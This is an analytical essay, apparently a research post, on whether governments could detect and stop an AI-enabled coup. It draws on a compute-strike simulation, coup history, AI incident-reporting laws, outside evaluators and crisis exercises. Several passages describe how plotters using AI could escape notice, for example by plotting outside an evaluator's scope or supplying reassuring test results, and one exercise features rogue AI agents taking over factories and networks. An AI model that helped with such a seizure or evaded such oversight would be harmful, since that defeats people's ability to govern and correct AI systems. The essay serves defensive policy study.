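The simulation has three levels of attack.

| Attack | What it destroys | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The largest data centres, or the factories that make advanced chips | Little delay from hitting data centres alone. Much more from hitting chip production, if it happens early |
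| Medium | Both at once | A peak delay not much greater, but attacks remain useful for longer |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90% of the new compute that comes online each month | By far the most effective |

Extensive attacks delay progress by roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence delay it by at most three years in every scenario. By then the country has installed most of the chips it needs, so destroying chip factories achieves less. Software is also improving so quickly that the country needs fewer chips.

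Destroying 90% of a country's compute does so little because factories keep producing new chips after data centres burn. If a country's total compute doubles every ten months, it will install as much in the next ten months as it already has. Even after losing 90% of its compute, it would be back to its old total in a little over nine months, if the factories kept delivering and somebody kept paying. The simulation assumes that somebody would keep paying. In reality, investors might be reluctant to put billions into a building that had just been bombed, though a government might step in.

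A country can also offset the damage by pooling its surviving compute. In the simulation, the government can give the leading company nine tenths of the remaining compute and nine tenths of everything built later. This almost offsets the effect of a medium attack. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. Suppose the leading company normally has 20% of the country's compute and a strike destroys half of the total. Nine tenths of the remaining half is 45% of the original total, more than twice what the company had before.

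In the simulation, strikes on compute can't hold back a determined state indefinitely, which is a serious problem for MAIM. The result is much weaker evidence about whether strikes could stop a coup, because the simulation measures the delay to training a future model, while a group that has begun its seizure only has to keep its existing model running for a few days. A country's ability to replace its chips within nine months would come too late to help the group.

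An outage of a few days might therefore be enough to interrupt a seizure, though it would be useless for delaying superintelligence. Suppose the group has hacked part of the army, and engineers need four days on average to regain control of it while the group's AI is offline. If the time they need is exponentially distributed, a three-day outage gives them a 53% chance of succeeding before the AI is back, and a ten-day outage gives them 92%. Repair times at data centres hit in 2026 are a better guide to whether a strike could cause such an outage than any forecast of chip production.

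But a coup may also need very little compute, which could make it harder to interrupt than a training run. If a plot uses 1% of a company's compute and can run on any surviving machine, a strike that destroys 90% still leaves ten times as much as the plot requires. To stop it, the side launching the strike would have to disable more than 99% of the compute, know which machines the plotters were using, or cut the connections between the surviving machines and the systems the plotters were trying to control. Plotters who also had to run the ministries and replace striking workers would have much less spare compute.

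Strikes during the preparation phase are closer to what the simulation measures. If the group is waiting for a model that doesn't exist yet, a one-year delay gives investigators another year to find the plot. But attacks on the chip supply work best early, before most of the chips are in place, and that is when governments have the least evidence that an attack is necessary.

Pooling compute could make a foreign strike help the plotters. A government that had just lost half of its data centres to a foreign enemy might hand most of the rest to its leading AI company as an emergency measure. If that company's chief executive was planning a coup, he would then control more than twice as much compute as before the strike, and his rivals would have almost none to resist him with.

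## What past coups show about speed and control of forces

The response and capture times in those calculations were assumptions. Past coups are the closest real evidence for them, because coups also involve a few people trying to take over a state before everyone else can react, and there have been hundreds since 1945. But coup plotters needed soldiers, and a group with enough AI might not.

### What the datasets count

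*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting leader. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. When soldiers rose in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell provisionally added the attempt to the list and promised to code the outcome within a week.

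By this definition, 227 of the 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010 succeeded, just under half. *Coups and regimes* gives a later count from the same data of 491 attempts and 245 successes, with attempts in about 4% of country-years.

Established democracies have seen very few coup attempts. Only 12 of Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts were in Europe, and four of those succeeded. Europe also had dictatorships for much of the period, including Portugal's, which officers overthrew in 1974. In a short interview, the political scientist Erica De Bruin notes that her book on coups concerns countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has (De Bruin (2021), *6+1 Questions*). So the overall success rate of one half is a poor guide to what would happen in Washington or London.

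The seven-day rule also doesn't measure how long a coup takes. A coup that overcame all resistance in three hours and one that took six days both count as successes. Powell and Thyne call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary", and *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall 2019) requires a month instead. Even a month can be too short to show that a coup will last. Johnny Paul Koroma seized power in Sierra Leone in May 1997, and Nigerian troops drove him out nine months later.

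A bigger difficulty is that an AI-enabled seizure of power might not count as a coup. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, in which a sitting leader takes illegal powers, and removed 52 of them from the lists they started with. An executive coup is usually a self-coup. They also require the perpetrators to belong to the state, which would exclude an AI company's chief executive with no officials on his side. Svolik (2014), in *The hunt for stable democracy*, likewise distinguishes coups from takeovers by incumbents. The datasets are therefore best for studying how armed forces behave in the first hours of a crisis, and much less useful for estimating anyone's odds of success.

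### Why a minority can win quickly

Davidson takes his view of coups from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had been on both sides of coups in Ghana. Singh's resulting book, *Seizing Power*, rejects two older theories, according to Orbach's (2017) review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. One treats a coup as a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side. The other treats it as a kind of election among officers, won by the more popular side.

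Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that it is hard to tell who is winning during a coup, and very dangerous to choose wrongly. Singh therefore calls a coup a coordination game, a situation in which everyone has a reason to do what they expect the others to do (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*).

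Suppose ten of an army's 100 units are in the plot, and each of the other 90 will join whichever side it expects most of the army to join. If they expect the government to win, the ten are alone. If they believe a broadcast announcing that the army has changed sides, all 100 may be backing the plotters within an hour, even if most commanders dislike the plotters. Davidson's claim that a loyal tenth might be enough rests on this reasoning.

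It also explains why plotters try to seize the broadcasting station, and why Singh advises them to announce that they have already won rather than explain their grievances. Senior generals have the best chance because other officers more readily believe the announcement when it comes from them.

Orbach, a historian, accepts most of this but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely were in Ghana, and his data exclude coups before 1950. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and for some hours undecided officers seemed to be shifting to their side. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, so hardly anyone could still expect them to win.

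That seems to me to add to Singh's theory more than refute it, since the emperor's order worked by changing what officers expected one another to do.

Plotters can also try to remove the leader, whose orders might change those expectations. Matthews (2025) studied 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that capturing the leader makes success significantly more likely. Presidential guards stationed near the leader make capture less likely.

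### Rival forces as a defence

Many rulers keep armed forces outside the army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force. De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that coups against these rulers are less likely to succeed. The main reason is that members of the second force have a motive to fight, because the new rulers might disband them, rather than that plotters find it harder to coordinate with a second force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that De Bruin reached this conclusion by comparing 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed.

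Rival forces have serious drawbacks. They don't reduce the number of coup attempts, and creating a new one raises the odds of an attempt in the following year, perhaps because the army resents it. De Bruin concedes that the causation could run the other way, since a ruler who expects a coup has more reason to create a guard. A rival force also makes a coup more likely to turn into a civil war. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) was unimpressed by such forces as a way to prevent coups.

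A government could apply the idea to compute by giving a separate force the job of guarding data centres and disconnecting them in an emergency. Human guards would have the motive De Bruin describes for resisting a coup, because they could lose their careers. Robots have no careers to lose, so they would resist only if their designers had built them to.

In an executive coup, a rival force may support the coup, because it usually answers to the leader. It can also turn on the leader. In 2023, the commander of Niger's presidential guard overthrew the country's elected president, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

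### Four failed attempts

The four attempts below all failed, so they show how defenders can win, not how often they do.

| Attempt | First move to collapse | Who held the decisive weapons | Strike on the plotters' base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers, April 1961 | About four days | Rebels had elite paratroopers; Paris kept most of the army and the nuclear test site | No |
| Moscow, August 1991 | Under three days | The plotters, on paper, including the nuclear command equipment | No |
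| Turkey, July 2016 | About 12 hours | Both sides had fighter jets | Yes, the next morning |
| South Korea, December 2024 | About six hours | The president attempting the takeover | No |

On the night of 21 April 1961, retired French generals who opposed Algerian independence took Algiers within a few hours, mainly with a parachute regiment of the Foreign Legion. The government feared that paratroopers would land in Paris next. Nearly two days after the revolt began, President Charles de Gaulle went on television and radio in uniform and forbade soldiers to obey the rebels. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many refused to cooperate with rebel officers. The revolt collapsed two days later.

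On the morning of 25 April, while the generals still held Algiers, France set off a nuclear device at its test site in the Sahara. By one account, the government hurried the test to keep the device out of the rebels' hands, but by another, the test was already due and the revolt had little to do with its timing. The explosion was much weaker than planned, which some people take as a sign of haste, though an ordinary technical failure would explain it equally well. If the first account is right, the government put the device beyond the rebels' reach within about three days without attacking them, but only because the people at the test site still obeyed Paris.

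The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they commanded far more force than their opponents. On the afternoon of 18 August they cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning they announced they were in charge. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building in Moscow.

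According to Orbach's account of Singh's research, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters lost confidence and, almost certain that their troops would disobey, called off the assault on the parliament at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards. The plotters had captured the country's leader but left Yeltsin free to organise resistance.

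The Soviet Union had three portable terminals for authorising a nuclear launch, held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. The plotters disabled Gorbachev's terminal when they cut his communications, and officers later took it back to Moscow. For about three days, a defence ministry run by a plotter held the equipment. It is uncertain whether the plotters could have launched anything, and the commanders of the main nuclear forces reportedly agreed not to carry out an order to launch. The terminals might have discouraged a foreign attack, but they could not help the plotters storm a building in central Moscow.

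**Turkey.** At about 10 p.m. on 15 July 2016, soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus while jets flew low over Ankara. According to the armed forces, about 1.5% of their personnel took part. The plotters used Akıncı air base, near Ankara, as their headquarters, and their aircraft bombed the parliament.

They also took over a television station and declared victory on air, in line with Singh's theory. But they hadn't captured President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who addressed the country by video call from a phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer convince a country with so many other channels, and that Singh underrated street protests.

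The next morning, roughly half a day after the coup began, loyal jets bombed the runways at Akıncı, one of their own country's bases, so that the plotters' aircraft couldn't take off. The coup was already failing by then, so the strike probably did more to shorten it than to decide it. The government also cut the mains electricity to Incirlik, a base it shares with the United States, because tankers from there had refuelled the plotters' jets. Incirlik ran on generators for about a week, which suggests that a power cut alone might do little to a well-equipped data centre.

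**South Korea.** This is the only executive coup of the four. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to make him lift it. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and staff barricaded the doors against the troops. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

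The special forces' helicopters reached the Assembly more than half an hour late because an officer in the command responsible for the capital's airspace held up their clearance. The vote came little more than an hour after they landed. Once inside, many soldiers moved slowly and avoided hurting people. The Constitutional Court later credited the vote to both the citizens who resisted and the half-heartedness of the soldiers and police. Nobody had to attack the president's forces, because enough of their members were reluctant to obey him.

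### Foreign aircraft on the same day

Two more recent coup attempts show that foreign forces can also arrive in time. Before dawn on 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin attacked the homes of the president and his military chief of staff, then briefly held the state television station. *Nigerian airstrikes helped foil coup attempt, Benin says* (Dzirutwe, Corey-Boulet and Adjoha, 2025) reports that the soldiers retreated to their base, where loyal troops surrounded them and Nigerian jets disabled their armoured vehicles. Benin's government said the strikes killed nobody. International IDEA's *Benin* (2025) adds that France helped with intelligence and that loyal forces regained control the same day.

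In August 2026, mutineers in Niger held the air base at the capital's airport for hours. They outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). Russian troops, whose headquarters in Niger was at the same airport, then intervened on the ground and from the air, and the government regained control within about a day.

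In both countries the government was still functioning and could ask for help. In Niger's 2023 coup, by contrast, the guard detained the president, and a day later the army command endorsed the takeover, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, tried to dislodge the new rulers but failed amid domestic and regional divisions (Obasi, *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*). Two years later he sent jets to Benin within hours. This contrast is fairly good evidence that foreign help depends on whether someone with a clear right to ask for it is still free to do so.

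### Plotters who announce themselves

If a government could respond to an AI-enabled seizure in one day on average, the simple formula would give it an 83% chance of striking within a five-day window, compared with 20% if it took 20 days. The Turkish and Beninese governments responded in less than a day. But both defeated the coups against them, and looking at successful defenders makes defenders in general seem quicker than they are. Governments that never managed to respond have no response time to include.

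Defenders in these cases also had an advantage they might not have against AI. They knew almost at once who was attacking them, because the plotters had said so on television. Plotters announce themselves because they can't win over thousands of undecided soldiers in secret.

A group that didn't need those soldiers could stay silent for much longer, letting the government blame a foreign state for its network failures, as some participants did in the RAND exercise, and announcing itself only when it was ready. A group that relied on human soldiers hesitating would still have to announce itself in some way, and defenders could then identify it as quickly as they did in Turkey.

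Defenders also knew what to strike, because Akıncı and the base in Benin were military sites containing the plotters' vehicles or aircraft. The data centre running the plotters' AI could be harder to identify, though disabling it might achieve more than bombing a runway.

### If the soldiers had been machines

The attempts in Algiers, Moscow and Seoul failed largely because people in uniform refused orders, or because the plotters expected them to. An automated flight-clearance system might have approved the Korean helicopters in seconds if it checked only that the request came from the proper command. Troops might then have reached the Assembly before enough lawmakers had arrived to hold a vote. In Moscow, the plotters would have had no reason to call off the assault if they had had machines that reliably carried out orders.

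Automation might also help defenders, because loyal people hesitate too. In Tokyo in 1936, generals took three days to defeat the rebels, partly because they wanted to avoid fighting in the centre of the city. Machines under the government's control could have moved sooner, if someone had the authority to order it. A plotter also couldn't win over a well-designed machine with a false broadcast, because it wouldn't fear being on the losing side. The plotter would have to corrupt it beforehand or hack it. Automation therefore makes a coup depend less on persuasion and more on who controls the software, which favours whoever supplied it.

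De Bruin said in November 2020 that militias, street gangs and sympathetic local police would not be enough to keep an American president in power without the military (Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*). That was reasonable for forces made up of people, but it would be less reassuring if the president, or a company, had many armed drones.

Human soldiers also remain a danger to a coup's leaders after it succeeds. Niger's rulers had been in power for three years when the mutiny of August 2026 began among junior officers and frontline troops. These soldiers were suffering heavy losses in a war the rulers had promised to win. At one garrison the previous year, soldiers angry about living conditions and missing supplies had detained the senior officers who came to negotiate. Rulers with an automated army would face much less risk of mutiny.

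### Plots that never reach the lists

Plots stopped early rarely enter the data. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because they are hard to verify and because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. Marshall and Marshall list plots but are less confident that they have covered them fully. Even some coups that were attempted openly and failed are easy to miss. The Moscow coup was in none of the 14 earlier lists that Powell and Thyne merged, so they added it themselves.

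The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the open attempts. Including the known conspiracies lowers the figure to 41%, and the true figure is probably lower, since nobody knows how many groups talked about a coup and gave up. Orbach describes Japanese officers who twice dropped their plans in the early 1930s when senior generals withdrew support or prepared to resist.

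*Coups and regimes* argues that the expected chance of success helps determine who attempts a coup. If plotters mostly go ahead when their chances look good, the success rate of actual attempts will be higher than it would be if everyone who considered a coup attempted one. For a government worried about compute, the plots that never became attempts matter more than the attempts on record, because they include plots that investigators ended during preparation, when a legal order or an arrest could still stop them.

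Turkey's 2016 coup attempt was nearly stopped before it began. On the afternoon of 15 July, an army officer warned the intelligence agency, and the plotters, fearing discovery, began that evening instead of at three the next morning. The streets were still full of people, many of whom later surrounded the tanks. More than 8,000 soldiers took part, and any of them who knew about the plot beforehand could have given the warning. A group that used AI for most of the work would have far fewer people who could expose it.

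## How long authorities have taken to notice and decide

Turkey's intelligence agency had a few hours' warning of the 2016 coup attempt because an army officer came forward. If a plot involved fewer people who could come forward, a government would depend more on laws requiring AI companies to report trouble and on outsiders allowed to inspect those companies.

### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect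 on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

A deadline of 15 days is useless against a seizure that lasts three. How much the shorter deadlines help depends on the window of vulnerability. Suppose a company discovers an incident at the first recognisable sign and reports it at the last permitted moment. If windows vary as they did in the earlier calculations, these are the chances that the window is still open when the report arrives:

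| Deadline | Window averaging 5 days | Window averaging 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California) | 5% | 88% |
| 72 hours (New York) | 55% | 98% |
| 24 hours (California, imminent danger) | 82% | 99% |

Officials would then still have to work out what the report meant, decide what to do and do it.

The definition of an incident is a bigger problem than the deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists four kinds of incident under the state's law: theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A chief executive telling the company's own model to plan a coup fits none of these at first. The executive is allowed to use the model, the model is under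 control, and the people it deceives are not its developer.

Actual harm would eventually qualify as a reportable incident. But California's bill counted a risk as catastrophic only if it would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A group could subvert a lot of military software without causing either. In a company-led coup, the plotters would also be the people responsible for sending the report.

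Other parts of these laws may be more useful. Members of the public will also be able to use New York's reporting system, and a report must say whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. California protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to submit summaries of their risk assessments every quarter, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A plot that took ten weeks could start after one summary and finish before the next. In January 2026, the institute knew of only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met the definition of a large developer.

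An employee who found evidence of a plot could call the police the same afternoon, sooner than the laws require the company to do anything. But an employee would first have to learn of the plot, and the police would have to believe such an unusual accusation against a well-known company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

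OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Giving evaluators access like an employee's is a real improvement on judging a company by its public models, because an evaluator who works in the building may hear about a new capability months before a customer does. But a plot limited to a few executives would be hidden from most employees, and so probably from the evaluator too. An evaluator with an agreed scope might also have no reason to look at the part of the company where the plot was under way.

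The right to publish is a poor way to raise an alarm, because a careful study takes too long for a crisis. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, which is reasonable for such a study. An evaluator who found signs of a coup would do better to call the authorities, but would first have to be confident enough to accuse the company hosting it. The comparison with bank examiners also slightly overstates METR's power, because an examiner's agency can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only tell people what it has found.

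A company that suddenly locked out its evaluators would attract attention, so plotters would probably leave the evaluators in place and plot somewhere else.

### A hidden preparation of eighteen months

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones it had hidden inside Russia to attack several air bases, one of them in Siberia. The attack was over within hours, but President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken a year, six months and nine days from the start of planning.

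Russia was in the fourth year of a full-scale war, its security services were hunting for Ukrainian saboteurs, and Ukrainian drones had hit its air bases before. Signs of the preparation may have been detectable for about 550 days, but still nobody recognised them in time, presumably because each visible part looked like ordinary commerce.

A group with AI could plan a seizure of power with very few people, and a company that already makes robots or moves freight would need less of a cover story. But a coup should leave more for authorities to notice than Ukraine's drone attack did. Ukraine needed only to get 117 drones, by its own count, within range of parked aircraft, while a coup has to deal with a government, an army and a capital city.

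The operation also wasn't decisive. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20, with perhaps ten destroyed. Either figure was a serious loss for Russia, but it kept bombing Ukraine. As with coups, plots that fail early are hard to count. Russia often announces that it has foiled Ukrainian attacks, and outsiders can't tell how many of those were real. The operation is therefore good evidence that a long preparation can stay hidden from an alert government, but not of how often that happens.

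### Eleven minutes past the last crash

On 11 September 2001 the American government had to respond within minutes. It already had aircraft on alert and a procedure for hijackings. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, reconstructed the morning in detail.

| Flight | Hijackers take over | Air defence learns of it | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | About 8:14 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:42 to 8:46 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
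| American 77 | 8:51 to 8:54 | 9:34, and only that it was missing | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

On 11 September 2001, an air traffic controller in Boston realised at about 8:24 that American 11 had been hijacked, after hearing one of the hijackers over the radio. The news reached the military's regional air-defence headquarters at 8:38, giving it about nine minutes' notice before the crash, the most it had for any of the four planes. The order to launch two fighters came at 8:46, as the plane hit the World Trade Center, and they were airborne by 8:53.

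Air defence also received a false report at 9:21 that American 11, which had crashed 35 minutes earlier, was still flying and heading for Washington. More fighters took off in response at 9:30 and were in the air when American 77 hit the Pentagon, but they had gone east over the ocean.

Vice President Dick Cheney authorised fighters to shoot down hijacked planes between 10:10 and 10:15, according to the 9/11 Commission, but the last plane had crashed at 10:03. His order reached the regional headquarters at 10:31, and officers there didn't pass it to the pilots because they weren't sure what the pilots should do with it.

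The decision was the slowest step, taking about 85 minutes from the first crash, while getting fighters off the ground took six or seven. But the late warnings did more to make a successful response impossible. Even if Cheney had given the order at 8:50, air defence would have had no warning of the second and fourth planes and almost none of the third, so a faster decision alone would have changed very little.

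Two other decisions that morning were much quicker. At 9:42 Ben Sliney, who was running the national air traffic command centre on his first day in the job, learned that a plane had hit the Pentagon. He ordered every aircraft in the country to land, and about 4,500 did. Passengers on United 93 heard by phone about the other planes and began fighting the hijackers at 9:57, less than half an hour after the takeover.

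Sliney could act quickly because he had direct control of the system and a mistaken order would have lost money and angered people but killed no one. An engineer at a grid company who can disconnect a data centre is in a similar position. The passengers could act quickly because they were on board and had learned what the attackers intended, which most data-centre staff would not know during a plot.

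### Six months over a reactor

Israel's strike on a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 is closer to the strikes that proponents of MAIM have in mind. According to American officials, Syria began building the reactor in about 2001. It disguised the shape of the building, and for years outsiders were not sure what was in it.

In early March 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside the building. In April Israel showed the evidence to the United States, hoping it would bomb the site. In July President George W. Bush told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that he preferred diplomacy. American analysts were confident that the building held a reactor but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they hadn't found the other facilities needed to make a bomb.

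Israel's security cabinet approved a strike on 5 September, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor shortly after midnight. Israel had taken about six years to notice the reactor, about six months to decide what to do, and a few hours to act, although its air force had been preparing during those six months.

Olmert thought the photographs of the reactor justified a strike, but Bush, given the same photographs, did not. Israel was nearer the reactor and had more to fear from it, so it needed less proof. Better intelligence may not produce a quick strike, because officials can agree about what a building contains and still disagree about what its owner means to do with it. A data centre leaves even more room for that disagreement than a reactor does.

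Israel could take six months because the reactor wasn't yet running. Israeli leaders wanted to destroy it before it started, since bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material, and they knew roughly how long they had. If the photographs had shown a reactor a week from starting, Israel would probably have decided within the week.

### The order of June 2026

The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models is the fastest case of a government stopping access to advanced AI. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. The Commerce Department's order arrived by letter on the evening of 12 June, and both models were unavailable within hours. They became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

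According to David Sacks, the order came after Anthropic refused a request. If officials found the security flaw at issue after the release, they took about three days to notice it, make the request, hear the refusal and decide on the order. They took longer if they had already found it in testing before the release.

Three days is quick for a decision that took a leading company's best products off the market. Because the order was reversible, officials could postpone much of the argument. A government that waited to settle every fact might have needed those 19 days before it acted.

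The order also shows that a company can turn off its models for everyone within hours once it decides to. That matters to a government when the company's leaders are honest but its model is dangerous or one of its customers is plotting a coup.

The Anthropic episode doesn't indicate how long officials would take to act against a company that refuses. If Anthropic had defied the order as well as the request, officials would have had to make a new decision about whether to go to court, send police or cut the power. They also knew whom to write to. Anyone could check that the public models were gone by trying to use them, but outsiders couldn't have checked that way whether a defiant company had stopped its internal copies.

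### What officials did in exercises

No government has yet had to decide whether an AI company or a president was using AI to take over the state. Crisis exercises are the nearest substitute. Smith and colleagues ran the robot insurgency scenario four times with a total of 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them analysts. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while in another, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

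The players, acting as the president's security advisers, were told that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that similar attacks were under way abroad, but not who was responsible.

The players soon found that they couldn't respond to all the suspects at once. If China had carried out the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had carried it out, they quickly needed China's help to lock down networks, and mobilising against China would have ruined their chance of getting that help.

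Some players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. Isolating data centres is the closest the exercise came to stopping an attacker's compute, and it's encouraging that players thought they could justify it without knowing who the attacker was. A government that isolates a suspicious data centre before identifying its user saves the time identification takes.

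But players stalled over how to shut down the vulnerable machines, and in all four runs they doubted that the government could do it on a wide scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, and for infrastructure they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They would also have needed cooperation from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines.

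In the second half, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were now taking over factories. All four groups wanted to hit back, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they weren't sure how best to do it. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephones and networks they would need to organise a response.

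Fear of further attacks made players more willing to take aggressive or disruptive steps. That willingness could speed up a real decision, but it could also lead a government to strike the wrong country.

Officials in Europe got stuck at an earlier point. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' government had publicly backed and funded its developer. Then a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared, this time with weights that anyone could download.

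Without agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not reliably test the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that their government had backed the wrong company.

FlowGPT's developer wasn't plotting anything. If it had been, its leaders could have used all three difficulties to gain time by describing the first attacks as a routine security problem, supplying reassuring test results and reminding ministers how much public money was at stake. Ministers would be slowest to move against a company on good terms with the government, which is also the kind of company most likely to get far with a coup.

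American officials might also misclassify a coup at first. The United States has treated most cyberattacks as crimes or natural disasters, according to a report on another set of mock cabinet meetings, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). A government that treats the first signs of a coup as a crime will send investigators, which is much less sensible when it has days to act than when it has months.

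*Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises with 119 participants in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic. Here too, participants most wanted early warning, in the form of better surveillance for new diseases. Doctors can detect a pandemic by counting sick people, but there is not yet an equivalent way to detect that a company's model has begun taking secret orders.

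### What a script leaves out

None of these exercises measures how long a government would take to notice and decide. RAND's sessions last two hours, and the designers choose when the game clock jumps ahead.

A script also removes some of the ways a real response can go wrong. In the game, all the advisers attended, none was in on the plot, and the president wanted their advice. In an executive coup, the president would be part of the plot and would already know what was happening. People taking part in an AI exercise will also suspect AI sooner than a duty officer would on a normal day. The exercises might therefore overstate how quickly authorities would notice. But real officials have staff, classified intelligence and existing plans, so they could also do better than the players did.

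Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, discusses AI companies' rehearsals for the aftermath of a major cyberattack and complains that the press treats a scenario as evidence of a real threat because serious people have imagined it. The same objection applies to coup scenarios. A RAND exercise can't show that an AI-enabled attack is likely, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario. Rich Girven of RAND claims only that the series, which also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise, adds structured feedback to a field that is still largely speculative.

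The exercises give more convincing evidence of what governments lack. Players from several countries and very different backgrounds kept asking who was responsible, whether the situation counted as a crisis and exactly what they could switch off. A government could prepare answers to the last two questions in advance.

### Which step was slowest

The exercises have no real durations to compare, but the four historical cases do.

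| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Acting | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, before 1 June 2025 | About 18 months, ending only with the attack | Too late to prevent the attack | Too late to prevent the attack | Noticing |
| United States, 11 September 2001 | 24 minutes for the first plane, 39 for the last | About 85 minutes from the first crash | 6 or 7 minutes to launch fighters; the shoot-down order never reached those pilots | Deciding |
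| Israel, 2007 | About six years from the start of building | About six months | One night | Noticing |
| United States, June 2026 | Within the three days after release, or earlier in testing | At most three days, if officials found the flaw after release | Hours | Probably deciding |

Acting was never the slowest step for a government that had forces or a cooperative company at hand. Earlier warning and an agreed standard of proof would therefore help a government more than faster aircraft. The coups in Turkey and Benin also fit this pattern, since the attackers had made themselves obvious and both governments struck them within a day.

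The time spent deciding ranged from about an hour and a half to six months, and much of the variation seems to depend on how long leaders thought they had. The earlier calculations assumed that response time and the window were independent. If leaders speed up when they can see a deadline, a government's chances against a short, obvious coup are better than those calculations suggest. But if a group seemed to be a year from success when it was a week away, the government would not see the deadline and would still be arguing about the evidence.

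## What attacks on data centres did in 2026

Even if a government recognises a plot, decides to strike and hits the right building, the plotters' computers may be running again the next day. Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies and governments, are the first real evidence of how quickly a strike stops compute and for how long.

### The afternoon of 1 March

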